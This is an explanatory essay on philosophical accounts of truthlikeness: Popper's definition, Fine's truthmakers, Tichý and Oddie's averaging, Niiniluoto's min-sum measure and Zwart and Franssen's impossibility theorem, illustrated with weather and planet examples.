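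### Fine's truthmakers

The logician Kit Fine (2019), in *Some Remarks on Popper's Qualitative Criterion of Verisimilitude*, defends Popper's definition as a "structural or Pareto criterion". Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses. We can't apply such a test until we specify which gains and losses count. On this reading, Popper had the right form of comparison but mistakenly counted every logical consequence as a separate gain or loss. Schurz and Weingartner's 1987 comparison has the same form but counts fewer consequences.

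In a companion paper, *Verisimilitude and Truthmaking*, Fine develops his own account within truthmaker semantics, building on first steps by Ken Gemes and Stephen Yablo (Raul Corazzon quotes the abstract and opening lines in an online bibliography). Truthmaker semantics explains the meaning of a statement by the states that make it true, and a state can be a small part of a world, such as its being hot. An exact truthmaker must be wholly relevant to the statement. Its being hot and windy guarantees that "hot" is true, but is not an exact truthmaker for "hot" because the wind is irrelevant. An exact truthmaker for a conjunction combines an exact truthmaker for each half. As *Teams, Truthmakers, Translations* (2026) notes, the usual step from "*p* and *q*" to "*p*" then fails, because an exact truthmaker for the conjunction need not be one for *p*.

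Fine's theory of content replaces that step with a notion of part. B is part of A if every truthmaker of A contains a truthmaker of B, and every truthmaker of B is contained in a truthmaker of A. "Hot" is part of "hot and rainy", but "hot or windy" is not part of "hot", because wind can make it true and the state of being hot contains no wind. This gives a reason to exclude *f*→*g* that does not depend on the sentence's form. It does not exclude *a*∧*f*, since two parts of a theory together make a larger part. An account that compares parts therefore still needs a way to avoid counting a compound in addition to its components.

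Fine calls his account hyperintensional, meaning that it can distinguish logically equivalent statements. "Hot" and "hot and rainy, or hot and dry" allow the same four worlds, but only the second has truthmakers that involve rain. There is no obvious reason why one of these forecasts should be nearer the truth than the other. Such distinctions are easier to justify in arithmetic. 7 + 5 = 13 seems nearer the truth than 7 + 5 = 113, but neither is true in any possible world, so a measure based only on worlds cannot separate them.

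### Infinite languages and the choice of what counts

The worked examples all have finitely many worlds, which counting requires but comparison by inclusion or entailment does not. "There are 0 or more planets" and "there are a million or more" both differ from the truth over infinitely many numbers, so the size of the symmetric difference ranks them equal. Assigning probabilities to the worlds avoids the tie, but someone has to choose them. Schurz and Weingartner's sum needs a finite list of consequences, and scientific laws, which contain "all" and "some", can have infinitely many instances. Recoverability is also harder to establish for languages with "all" and "some", because the known general proof relies on second-order quantifiers, which range over properties as well as things.

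Counting mistakes also requires choosing which statements are basic. Suppose the basic statements are "there are exactly eight planets", "there are exactly nine" and so on. Since there are eight planets, someone who says ten is wrong about two statements, "exactly eight" and "exactly ten". Someone who says ten billion is also wrong about two, so counting mistakes cannot rank the answers. If the basic statements are instead "there are at least eight", "there are at least nine" and so on, the answer ten is still wrong about two, "at least nine" and "at least ten", but ten billion is wrong about almost ten billion. Both lists can express every answer to the question, and there is no logical reason to prefer either. The second gives the sensible ranking because answers that are further apart differ on more of its statements, so whoever chooses it has already decided which numbers are alike.

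## Tichý and Oddie: average distance from the actual world

Supporters of the likeness approach decide how similar the possible worlds are before they rank any statements, since anyone who has to decide which numbers are alike might as well do so explicitly.

Niiniluoto dates the approach to 1974, when the Finnish philosopher Risto Hilpinen and the Czech logician Pavel Tichý arrived at it independently. Tichý sketched his version at the end of his paper refuting Popper's definition and worked it out two years later. In *The Poverty of the Popperian Program for Truthlikeness*, Oddie (1986) argued that the latest attempt to revive Popper's programme had failed because the programme itself was flawed, and that realists already had an alternative.

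### Distance between worlds

Tichý measured the distance between two worlds by counting the features on which they differ. "Hot, rainy and windy" and "hot, rainy and still" differ only in the wind, so the distance between them is 1. Mathematicians call this the city-block distance, because it works like counting the blocks between two addresses on a grid of streets.

The eight kinds of weather fit on the corners of a cube. One direction runs from hot to cold, another from rainy to dry, and the third from windy to still. Each edge joins two worlds that differ in a single feature, and the distance between any two worlds is the smallest number of edges on a path between them. Worlds 2, 3 and 5 are one edge away from the actual world, world 1. Worlds 4, 6 and 7 are two edges away, and world 8 ("cold, dry and still") is three. The forecasts with one, two and three mistakes are therefore at distances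 1, 2 and 3.

The cube also gives the distances between worlds that are not actual. Worlds 2 and 3 are each one step from world 1, but they are two steps from each other. We need these distances to work out how close to the truth a forecast would be if the weather were different.

Counting mistakes treats every feature as equally important, but the approach also allows unequal weights. Oddie, in *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, considers a case in which temperature counts twice as much as rain. If it also counted twice as much as wind, "cold, rainy and windy" would be at distance 2, the same as "hot, dry and still", although it contains one mistake rather than two. Logic does not determine the weights or which features to count. The choice of features gives rise to the best-known objection to the whole approach, that its rankings depend on vocabulary.

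### From worlds to statements

A complete forecast allows one world, so its distance from the truth is that world's distance from the actual world. "Hot" allows four worlds at various distances, so we need a rule for combining the distances.

Hilpinen compared statements by how far the nearest and furthest worlds they allow are from the actual world. On his account, one statement is closer to the truth than another if neither distance is greater and at least one is smaller. A falsehood can therefore never be closer to the truth than a true statement, even a tautology, because every true statement allows the actual world and so has a nearest world at distance zero. In 1977 Niiniluoto removed this restriction by averaging the two distances, but his rule still ignores the worlds in between.

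The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The compatibility of the approaches*, another supplement to the main entry, explains why this matters. On the cube, suppose one statement allows the actual world, its three neighbours and world 8, while another allows world 8, its three neighbours and the actual world. Both have a nearest world at distance 0 and a furthest at distance 3, so both score 1.5. But most of the worlds the first statement allows are at distance 1, and most of those the second allows are at distance 2. Averaging over all five worlds instead gives scores of 1.2 and 1.8.

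This is Tichý and Oddie's average measure. If A allows *n* worlds at distances *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ from the actual world, then

distance of A from the truth = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ)/*n*

"Hot or rainy", for example, allows worlds 1 to 6. Their distances add up to 7, so the average is 7/6, or about 1.17. A lower average means a statement is closer to the truth.

| Statement | True or false | Distances of the worlds it allows | Average |
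|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy (the whole truth) | True | 0 | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | True | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| Hot, rainy and still | False | 1 | 1.0 |
| Hot | True | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1.0 |
| Hot or rainy | True | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.17 |
| Hot and dry | False | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| Hot or not hot | True | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Cold | False | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2.0 |
| Cold, dry and windy | False | 2 | 2.0 |
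| Cold and dry | False | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| Cold, dry and still | False | 3 | 3.0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives average distances of 1.3 for "hot" and 1.7 for "cold". These must be slips, because the entry's own totals of 4 and 8, each divided by four worlds, give 1.0 and 2.0. The entry also says that the false "hot, rainy and still" is closer to the truth than the true "hot", but with the corrected average they are equally close.

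However, some false statements are closer to the truth than some true ones. "Hot, rainy and still", for example, is closer than both "hot or rainy" and a tautology. False statements also differ in their distance from the truth, and strengthening one can reduce or increase that distance. Adding an arbitrary claim to a false theory therefore no longer guarantees an improvement. Moving from "still" (2.0) to "hot, rainy and still" (1.0) halves the distance, while moving from "cold" (2.0) to "cold and dry" (2.5) increases it.

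For a statement that simply lists some features, such as "hot and dry", the score is one for each mistake plus a half for each feature left out. "Hot" leaves out two features, so it ties with a forecast that covers all three and gets one wrong. A forecaster who knows nothing about the wind can therefore expect the same score with or without a guess, since guessing replaces half a mistake with an even chance of none or one. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, sketches Tichý's method as the share of a theory's guesses that are wrong, which leaves omissions out of the count. That gives the right order for complete forecasts, but "hot" contains one guess, which is right, so it would score as well as the whole truth.

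The measure also has a use in information theory. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap measured the information in a statement by how much it rules out. Whatever the actual weather, "hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, dry and still" both score 0.875, because each rules out seven of the eight worlds. *On Quantifying Semantic Information* explores Tichý and Oddie's measure as an alternative for cases where information is supposed to be true, and on that measure a forecast that gets all three conditions wrong ranks last.

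### Oddie's argument for averaging

So far, the case for averaging is that it gives sensible answers in a few examples, and other rules might do the same. Schurz and Weingartner regard this as the main weakness of the likeness approach. They object that even if everyone agreed on the distances between worlds, there would be many ways to turn those into a distance for a statement, and apparently no objective way to choose one.

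In response, Oddie proposes three principles that he thinks any supporter of the likeness approach should accept, and argues that only averaging satisfies them.

Under the principle of **uniform distance**, if all the worlds that a statement allows are equally far from the actual world, the statement is at that distance too. For example, "windy, and either hot or rainy but not both" allows worlds 3 and 5, each with one mistake, so the statement should be at distance 1, which is also its average distance. Niiniluoto's min-sum measure breaks this principle because it also penalises a statement for allowing more worlds.

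**Pareto.** If we replace an allowed world with one at least as close to the actual world, the statement does not move further from the truth. "Hot and dry" allows worlds 3 and 4, at distances 1 and 2. Replacing world 4 with world 2, which is at distance 1, lowers the average from 1.5 to 1.

**Difference.** The effect of such a replacement depends only on how far away the old and new worlds are and how many worlds the statement allows, not on which other worlds it allows. When world 2 replaced world 4 in the last example, the average fell by 0.5. Making the same replacement in a statement that allows worlds 4 and 8 lowers the average from 2.5 to 2, again by 0.5, although the other world is now much further away.

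The reason these principles lead to averaging is roughly as follows. Consider all the statements that allow some fixed number of worlds, *n*.

1. By the difference principle, swapping one world for another has the same effect whatever the other worlds are. So each world makes its own contribution to the total, and the contribution depends only on that world's distance.
2. If all *n* worlds are at the same distance *d*, the uniform distance principle makes the total *d*. The *n* contributions are equal, so each is *d*/*n*.
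3. The distance of any statement is therefore the sum of its worlds' distances divided by *n*, which is the average.

If some worlds count for more than others, a more general version of the argument leads to a weighted average.

This reasoning has a small gap. The second step needs *n* different worlds at each distance. Larger frameworks supply them at every distance except zero, where the actual world is the only one. The principles, as the encyclopedia states them, therefore also allow a measure that equals the average distance, minus 0.1 if the statement is true and allows more than one world. We could exclude such bonuses by requiring continuity, so that a world almost exactly like the actual one counts almost exactly as the actual one does. A likeness theorist would probably accept that requirement.

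The difference principle is more open to dispute. Suppose we care mainly about how close a theory's nearest allowed world is to the actual world. Replacing world 4 with world 2 leaves this distance at 1 for "hot and dry", but reduces it from 2 to 1 for the statement that allows worlds 4 and 8. Anyone who thinks this distance matters will expect the replacement to have different effects in the two cases, and so will reject the principle. Oddie's argument shows what an opponent of averaging has to deny, but not that the opponent is wrong to deny it.

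### When a stronger truth scores worse

The main objection is that averaging violates the value of content for truths. "Hot or dry" is at distance 1.5, the same as a tautology, while the weaker truth "hot, dry or windy" is closer, at 1.43.

The weaker statement allows one extra world, world 5, at distance 1. Adding a world lowers the average distance whenever that world is closer than the previous average. A true statement can even score worse than a tautology, which rules out nothing. "Hot, rainy and windy, or else cold and dry" rules out five of the eight worlds, all of them wrong, but the three it allows, worlds 1, 7 and 8, are at distances 0, 2 and 3, so it averages 1.67.

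*A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* shows that the principle still holds among statements that join basic truths with "or", and among those that join them with "and". For example, the average distance is 1.0 for "hot", 1.17 for "hot or rainy" and 1.29 for "hot, rainy or windy". The violations come from statements that mix truths with falsehoods.

Oddie notes that some philosophers reject averaging for this reason alone. The reply in the encyclopedia uses a series of statements about planets to argue that the principle itself is mistaken. There are eight planets, so the distance of any other number is its difference from 8. The series starts with the false statements "there are between 10 and 20 planets" and "between 11 and 20", and continues up to "exactly 20". Each statement is stronger than the one before because it rules out one more number, but it seems further from the truth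 because that number was the closest to 8 of those left.

Adding the true answer, 8, to each statement gives "8, or between 10 and 20", "8, or between 11 and 20", and so on. These statements are all true and each is stronger than the last, so by Popper's principle they must get closer to the truth. Adding 9 instead of 8 makes the statements false again, but only just, and this series seems to get further from the truth, as the original one did. According to the argument, it would be very odd if the series with 8 improved steadily while the almost identical series with 9 got steadily worse. So the series with 8 must get worse too, and a stronger truth can be further from the whole truth than a weaker one.

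The average measure agrees at first, but not all the way:

| Lowest number in the range | From that number to 20 | The same range, or 8 | The same range, or 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.42 | 6.5 |
| 11 | 7.5 | 6.82 | 6.91 |
| 14 | 9.0 | 7.88 | 8.0 |
| 17 | 10.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| 19 | 11.5 | 7.67 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

The distances in the last two columns rise until the range starts at 17 and then fall. By the end, "8 or 20" is closer to the truth than "8, or between 10 and 20", because the correct answer makes up half of the possibilities instead of a twelfth. So averaging does not support the judgement that both series get steadily worse. The argument against Popper needs only one step at which a stronger truth is worse, and the early steps provide one. But anyone who relies on the whole series is also arguing against averaging.

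A defender of Popper's principle can also question the comparison between 8 and 9. However close 9 is, a statement that includes 8 allows the correct answer, while one that includes 9 instead rules it out. If truth matters in its own right, this difference is not marginal. But "8, or between 11 and 20" excludes 10 while keeping 20, which is a strange way to improve if the point is to be near 8.

This disagreement stems from another about method. Tichý tested definitions against judgements about particular cases, while Popper and Miller gave more weight to general principles and distrusted untrained intuition. The planets series will persuade people who share Tichý's attitude more than those who share Popper's.

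Kuipers also criticises averaging. He thinks it should account for how many worlds a statement allows, and proposes dividing the average likeness by that number. "Hot, rainy and still" and "hot" both have an average likeness of 2/3, but the first allows one world and the second allows four, so they would no longer tie, scoring 2/3 and 1/6. This rewards precision, but Kuipers acknowledges that it doesn't restore Popper's principle in general. It also gives up uniform distance, since two equally good guesses joined by "or" now score half as much as either alone.

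### Richer languages

To be of much use to a realist, the method has to work for more than three yes-or-no questions about the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extending the likeness approach to first-order and higher-order frameworks* describes how far it can be extended. The method starts with a question and treats each complete answer as a world. If the question is how many planets there are, the complete answers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the distance between them is obvious, but for other questions somebody has to construct a distance.

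Suppose we ask which of the eight kinds of weather ever occur in some place. A complete answer consists of a yes or no for each kind, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. In one of these, no weather ever occurs, so 255 are possible. The logician Jaakko Hintikka called such complete answers constituents and showed that every sentence of this simple sort of language is equivalent to a list of constituents joined by "or". If we can measure the distance between constituents, we can average as before.

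Niiniluoto at first measured the distance between two constituents by counting the kinds on which they disagree. Suppose every day is hot, rainy and windy. On one theory, every day is cold, rainy and windy, and on another, every day is cold, dry and still. Each theory is wrong about two kinds of weather, the one that occurs and the one it puts in its place, so the count ranks them equal even though the first is right about the rain and wind.

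Tichý's solution was to pair the kinds of weather in one constituent with those in the other and take the average distance between the members of each pair, using the pairing that makes this average smallest. This puts the two theories at distances 1 and 3. When one constituent contains more kinds than the other, several of its kinds have to share a partner, and the rule can then fail to give a genuine distance. For example, one theory might say that only worlds 1 and 2 occur, a second that only worlds 2 and 8 occur, and a third that exactly these three occur. By Tichý's rule the first two theories are 1.5 apart, but the first is only 2/3 from the third, and the third only 1/3 from the second. Going through the third theory is therefore shorter than going directly from the first to the second, which is impossible for a genuine distance. Oddie repaired the rule by requiring each kind to keep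 the same weight in the pairing that it has in its own constituent. With that change, the route through the third theory also comes to 1.5.

The same technique works for sentences about relations, such as "everyone who loves another is loved by the other". Their constituents are branching trees, and Oddie's rule can match one tree with another. Some theories have no finite constituent, because no finite depth of nested "all" and "some" is enough to express them. For these, Oddie and Niiniluoto take the limit of the distances as the nesting gets deeper.

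A sentence with "all" can report that every raven is black without implying that ravens have to be, so it isn't enough to express a law of nature. The philosopher L. J. Cohen complained in 1980 that work on truthlikeness ignored the aim of much of science, which he called "physically necessary truth". Oddie responded by using higher-order languages, which can describe a law as a relation between properties, and Niiniluoto by using languages with a symbol for natural necessity.

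Continuous quantities, such as mass and position, are still a problem. Constituents are manageable because they are finite, but a quantity with infinitely many possible values makes them infinite. Niiniluoto has defined distances between mathematical functions directly, but according to the encyclopedia nobody has found a good way to combine functions with properties and relations in a single system of constituents. The theories of Kepler and Newton are about continuous quantities, so a likeness theorist comparing them has to choose a distance made for that problem.

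## Niiniluoto: nearness to being true combined with information

"There are nine planets" and "there are between nine and nine billion planets" are both false, but one more planet would make either of them true, so in that sense they are equally close to being true. The first is much closer to the whole truth because it gives almost exactly the right number of planets. Averaging blends these two kinds of closeness into one number. Hilpinen and Niiniluoto measured them separately before combining them.

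### Hilpinen's two factors

Hilpinen compared the nearest and furthest allowed worlds using a picture from the philosopher David Lewis, who arranged possible worlds in nested spheres around the actual one to explain claims about what would have happened if things had been different. Hilpinen's truth factor is the distance from the actual world to the nearest allowed world, and his information factor is the distance to the furthest.

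The truth factor is zero for every true statement, so "hot", "hot or not hot" and the whole truth are equally close to being true, but their information factors are 2, 3 and 0 respectively. In *Successful science without miracles*, Niiniluoto likewise denies full truthlikeness to logical truths, because they give no information.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hilpinen saw his account as a refinement of Popper's, with the furthest world a statement allows used in place of its content. This is a crude substitute, because statements that differ greatly in content can still tie. "Hot, rainy and windy, or else cold, dry and still" rules out six of the eight kinds of weather and a tautology rules out none, but both allow worlds 1 and 8, so they tie on both factors. On this account, strengthening a true statement never takes it further from the truth, but may not bring it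 closer.

### Building the measure

Niiniluoto kept the truth factor and replaced the furthest world with a sum over all the allowed worlds. He set out this min-sum measure in *Truthlikeness* (1987) and restated it in 2020. For example, "cold and dry" allows worlds 7 and 8.

1. Find the distance of the nearest allowed world. The two worlds are at distances 2 and 3, so the minimum is 2.
2. Add up the distances of all the allowed worlds. The sum is 5.
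3. Put both numbers on a scale from 0 to 1. The greatest possible distance is 3, so the minimum becomes 2/3. The distances of all eight worlds add up to 12, so the sum becomes 5/12.
4. Multiply each number by a weight and add the results.

Niiniluoto, in *Belief Revision and Truthlikeness*, writes the weights as γ and γ′, each between 0 and 1. In words, the formula is

distance of A from the truth = γ × (minimum / greatest possible distance) + γ′ × (sum for A / sum for all worlds)

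Kuipers adds that the two weights together should not exceed 1, or the distance might.

The sum measures how weak a statement is, but it counts remote worlds more heavily. Ruling out world 8 lowers it by 3, while ruling out world 2 lowers it by only 1. This reflects Niiniluoto's demand that a good theory exclude "bad" possibilities, meaning those far from the truth. The sum is also Tichý and Oddie's average distance multiplied by the number of allowed worlds.

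The sum alone would be a poor measure of distance from the truth. "Cold" has a sum of 8 and "cold, dry and still" has a sum of 3, so by this measure a forecaster could get closer to the truth by adding two mistakes. The truth factor has to correct for this, and whether it succeeds depends on the weights.

The first weight, γ, expresses how much an inquirer minds being wrong even in the best case that their answer allows. The second, γ′, expresses how much they mind leaving possibilities open, especially remote ones. Suppose a forecaster knows that it will be hot and rainy but has no idea about the wind. "Hot and rainy" is at distance γ′/12. If she also guesses about the wind, she has an even chance of distance 0 or γ/3 + γ′/12. Guessing is worse on average whenever γ is more than a quarter of γ′. If both weights are 0.5, her distance is about 0.04 if she leaves out the wind and averages about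 0.10 if she guesses. On the average measure, her expected score is the same either way.

### When getting everything wrong scores better

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy omits the third step and presents the measure as the plain average of the minimum and the sum. The table compares this version with the normalised one, using weights of 0.5 in both.

| Statement | Minimum | Sum | Without normalising | Normalised |
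|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy (the whole truth) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.042 |
| Hot | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.167 |
| Hot, rainy and still | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.208 |
| Hot and dry | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.292 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.417 |
| Hot or not hot | 0 | 12 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Cold | 1 | 8 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Cold and dry | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.542 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.625 |

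Without normalising, "cold, dry and still" (3) is closer to the truth than "cold and dry" (3.5). A forecaster who has got two things wrong and said nothing about the wind could therefore get closer to the truth, on this measure, by getting the wind wrong too, because the extra mistake adds 1 to the minimum but takes 2 off the sum.

The encyclopedia describes this result as a flaw in an otherwise attractive measure. It also says that "cold, dry and still" comes out further from the truth than "cold", but its own figures give "cold, dry and still" a distance of 3 and "cold" a distance of 4.5, so the problem is worse than the entry suggests. Each step from "cold" to "cold and dry" to "cold, dry and still" adds a mistake and lowers the distance, just as adding green cheese improved a false theory when only truth content counted.

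Normalising reverses the order of the three statements. Their distances are now 0.5, 0.542 and 0.625, so the distance grows with each mistake. The earlier order arose because the sum can reach 12 and the minimum only 3, so averaging the raw numbers is equivalent to giving the normalised sum four times the weight of the normalised minimum.

Normalising solves the problem only for some choices of weights, though. The third mistake adds γ/3 to the distance through the minimum and subtracts γ′/6 through the sum. If γ is less than half of γ′, getting everything wrong is again better than getting two things wrong and staying silent on the third. Going from "cold" to "cold and dry" adds γ/3 and subtracts γ′/4, so it makes the forecast worse only if γ is more than three quarters of γ′.

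### What the measure gets right

The case for the min-sum measure is that, with suitable weights, it preserves Popper's principle for true statements without extending it to false ones. Every true statement has a minimum of 0, so only its sum matters. A logically weaker truth allows extra worlds, each at some distance from the actual one, so its sum is larger. "Hot or dry" has a sum of 9 and "hot, dry or windy" has a sum of 10, so the stronger statement is closer to the truth, whereas averaging puts the weaker one closer. Under the min-sum measure, a stronger truth is closer than a weaker one for any weights, as long as γ′ is not zero.

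Niiniluoto thinks an account of scientific progress must treat it as progress when a true theory is replaced by a logically stronger true one, and he rejects Oddie's measure as such an account because it does not guarantee this. He also counts the step from a false theory to its truth content as progress. On the min-sum measure, that step always brings a theory closer to the truth, because adding the actual world to those the theory allows reduces the minimum to 0 and leaves the sum unchanged. The distance for "cold", for example, falls from 0.5 to 0.333.

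For Niiniluoto, moving from ignorance to a false but informative theory can also be progress, which was never possible under Popper's definition. In the table, "hot, rainy and still" is much closer to the truth than the tautology "hot or not hot". "Cold, dry and windy" is also closer than the tautology, at a distance of 0.417 against 0.5, even though it is wrong about two of the three things. Someone who finds that too generous can raise γ to more than 1.25 times γ′, which makes the tautology closer.

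Strengthening a false theory can make it more or less truthlike. "Still" is at a distance of 0.5 from the truth, and adding the truths "hot" and "rainy" reduces this to 0.208. But adding a truth can also make a false theory less truthlike. Niiniluoto gives an example, adjusted here to eight planets because Pluto no longer counts as one. Astronomers falsely believe that there are 10 or 20 planets, and then learn the truth that there are 8 or 20. Only 20 is compatible with both, so they have to give up 10, the better of their two guesses.

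The min-sum measure also gives Popper's side an answer to the argument from the planets series. On this measure, the series from "8, or between 10 and 20" to "8 or 20" and the matching series with 9 both get steadily closer to the truth, because the nearest number stays the same throughout each series and every step removes a wrong answer from the sum. Averaging puts "9 or 20" and "9, or between 10 and 20" at the same distance from the truth, 6.5, so it too gives no support to a critic who still insists that the first is further away.

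### Who sets the weights

Kuipers complains of "puzzling parameters" and thinks the measure adds two different kinds of thing, since the minimum is a distance and the normalised sum is a ratio of distances. He calls the use of the sum "ingenious but also somewhat ad hoc", a device for satisfying Popper's principle. He also objects that the score of a complete forecast is not simply its world's distance. For example, "cold, dry and still" is at the greatest possible distance, 1, but scores 0.625. This objection is minor, since the measure shrinks the distances of all complete forecasts in the same proportion and so does not change their order.

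The choice of weights is more serious, because it affects what kind of account this is. With three features, if γ is more than 1.5 times γ′, the statement furthest from the truth is "cold, dry and still", as likeness theorists expect. If γ is less than three quarters of γ′, it is "cold, dry or still", as on Miller and Kuipers's symmetric-difference measure. Between those ratios, it is the claim that at least two of "cold", "dry" and "still" are true. Zwart noticed that the measure can produce either a content ordering or a likeness ordering, and Niiniluoto agreed. If γ is more than 2.75 times γ′, no false statement is closer to the truth than a tautology, which was also one of the worst features of Popper's definition.

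Kuipers mentions a variant without weights, which scores a statement by multiplying 1 minus the normalised minimum by 1 minus the normalised sum. It still satisfies Popper's principle for truths. But a tautology and "cold, dry and still" both score 0, which is hard to accept whether one cares more about avoiding error or avoiding ignorance. Multiplying the factors is also a choice about how to trade error against ignorance, as weighting them is, but it is harder to adjust.

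Niiniluoto's defence starts from the idea that inquiry always addresses some cognitive problem, a question that somebody wants answered. Niiniluoto (2021), in *Approaching probabilistic laws*, says that we can choose the target to suit the problem. The target might be a description of particular individuals in one case and a general theory in another. The weights can be defended in the same way, on the grounds that they should also suit the problem. A rescue team with many helicopters mainly needs its list of search areas to include one close to the missing walker, so it should set γ high. A team with one helicopter also needs the list to be short, so it has reason to raise γ′.

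This is a reasonable reply, since people differ in how they trade error against ignorance. It means that two inquirers who agree on all the facts may rank the same pair of theories differently without either being mistaken. A realist who wants to say that Newton was nearer the truth than Kepler, regardless of anyone's interests, may find that disappointing. But the weights affect the ranking only when one theory has the smaller minimum and the other has the smaller sum. A theory with both is closer to the truth for any positive weights. The weights never affect the order of complete forecasts or of true statements.

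Suitable weights, however, depend on the size of the framework as well as on the inquirer's interests. Suppose we describe the weather with ten yes-or-no features instead of three, and keep both weights at 0.5. A forecaster who makes one wrong claim and leaves the other nine features open is at distance 0.325. With two wrong claims the distance falls to 0.25, and with three it falls to 0.231. It rises only with the fourth wrong claim, to 0.244.

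With *n* features, a second mistake raises the normalised minimum by 1/*n* but always lowers the normalised sum by 1/4. The second mistake counts against the forecaster only if γ is more than *n*/4 times γ′, which is 0.75 times for three features and 2.5 times for ten. To keep some false statements closer to the truth than a tautology, γ must also stay below roughly *n* times γ′. Some weights meet both conditions in any framework of this kind, but equal weights stop working once there are four features. An inquirer who adds detail to a question may therefore have to change the weights, even if her attitude to error and ignorance has not changed.

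## Why no measure satisfies every reasonable condition

Tichý, Oddie and Niiniluoto can agree on how far each kind of weather is from the actual weather and still disagree about statements that allow several kinds. "Hot or dry", for example, allows six. It is closer to the truth than a tautology on the min-sum measure but not on the average measure. Examples have not settled the disagreement, because each side can find some that count against the other's measure. A more general approach is to ask which conditions a measure can satisfy at the same time.

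*A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* lists four that philosophers often discuss:

- One false statement can be closer to the truth than another.
- A false statement can be closer to the truth than a true one.
- Of two true statements, the logically stronger is closer to the truth (the value of content for truths).
- Strengthening a false statement can take it further from the truth.

These conditions are compatible, since the min-sum measure with suitable weights satisfies all four. Conflicts arise when philosophers add conditions on how to combine content with likeness, or on how a statement's score should depend on the worlds it allows.

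### Arrow's theorem applied to truthlikeness

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a group can combine its members' rankings into a single ranking. Majority voting doesn't always work. If three voters rank the options in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Arrow wanted a procedure that always produces a ranking and meets two conditions. If every voter prefers A to B, so should the group (unanimity), and the group's order of A and B should depend only on how the voters rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). He proved that with three or more options, the only procedure that meets both conditions is a dictatorship, in which one voter's preferences always become the group's (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014).

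*An impossibility theorem for verisimilitude* (Zwart and Franssen 2007) proves a similar result about truthlikeness. Here the options are statements, and two rankings replace the voters. The content ranking puts A at least as close to the truth as B if B allows every world that A allows, apart from the actual one. The likeness ranking is essentially Hilpinen's, which compares the nearest and furthest worlds that the statements allow.

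Adding truths to "hot" improves it in both rankings. The rankings differ when mistakes are added to "cold". The content ranking puts "cold, dry and still" first, "cold and dry" second and "cold" last, and the likeness ranking reverses this order.

Arrow's proof assumes that voters can rank the options in any combination of ways. Some combinations of content and likeness rankings never occur, so the proof does not carry over directly, and Zwart and Franssen instead go through the possible cases. Three statements about the weather illustrate the main step.

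| Statement | Worlds allowed | Place in content ranking | Nearest and furthest distances | Place in likeness ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: cold, dry and still | 8 | 1st | 3, 3 | 3rd |
| Y: hot, rainy and windy, or else cold and dry | 1, 7, 8 | 2nd | 0, 3 | 1st |
| Z: cold | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3rd | 1, 3 | 2nd |

1. Both rankings put Y above Z, so by unanimity the combined ranking must too.
2. The rankings disagree about X and Y, and they disagree in the same way about X and Z. In both cases X is higher on content and lower on likeness.
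3. If we treat every disagreement of this kind as a tie, X ties with Y and with Z. Then Y and Z also tie, which contradicts step 1.
4. So whenever the rankings disagree in this way, the combined ranking must follow content every time or likeness every time.

Similar arguments show that whichever ranking prevails in these conflicts also prevails when the other has a tie. Zwart and Franssen conclude that no general procedure can combine content and likeness fairly, because one of them is always the dictator.

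The fourth step assumes that we must resolve conflicts with the same pattern in the same way, whatever the statements are about. Zwart and Franssen defend this by saying that a general procedure should treat statements as "black boxes" and use only their positions in the two rankings. The min-sum measure also uses the size of the differences, so it resolves the following two conflicts differently even though they have the same pattern. With equal weights, it puts "cold" (0.5) closer to the truth than "cold, dry and still" (0.625), in agreement with the likeness ranking. But it puts "cold, and either rainy and windy or dry and still" (0.33) closer than a tautology (0.5), in agreement with the content ranking.

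Voting theory has a good reason to ignore such information, since it is hard to compare how strongly two people feel. That reason is weaker here, because anyone who accepts distances between worlds already has numbers to compare. The theorem therefore rules out only a fair compromise based on rankings alone. Zwart and Franssen add, without giving the proof, that any weights that make the min-sum measure treat all such conflicts alike also make content the dictator. This result depends on their leaving some pairs of worlds unranked, such as two worlds with different single mistakes. If those worlds count as equally close to the actual one, a large enough weight on the truth factor makes likeness the dictator instead.

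Zwart and Franssen do not think philosophers should stop combining likeness and content. Burger and Heidema, for example, rank statements by likeness first and use content for some of the pairs that likeness leaves unranked, while Zwart does the reverse. Both methods make one consideration a dictator, which may be reasonable in a particular context. Giving up realism wouldn't avoid the problem, because a measure of how well false theories fit the observations also has to balance wrong answers against missing ones.

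### Two objections to the theorem

Oddie objects that Zwart and Franssen define both camps too narrowly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, their definitions exclude the best-known member of each. The content ranking puts "cold, dry and still" above "cold", but Popper's original definition does not rank one false statement above another. The likeness ranking conflicts with Tichý's averaging over "exactly one or all three of hot, rainy and windy" and "at least two of the three, or none". Both statements allow the actual world, and the furthest worlds they allow are at distances 2 and 3 respectively, so the likeness ranking puts the first higher. Averaging puts the second higher because the average distances are 1.5 and 1.2.

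Zwart and Franssen counted both Popper and Tichý as fitting their definitions, and Oddie is right on this point. He proposes a looser test for each camp. A content account need only respect the value of content for truths, and a likeness account need only make truthlikeness depend on how similar worlds are to the actual one. The min-sum measure passes both tests, so a compromise is possible after all.

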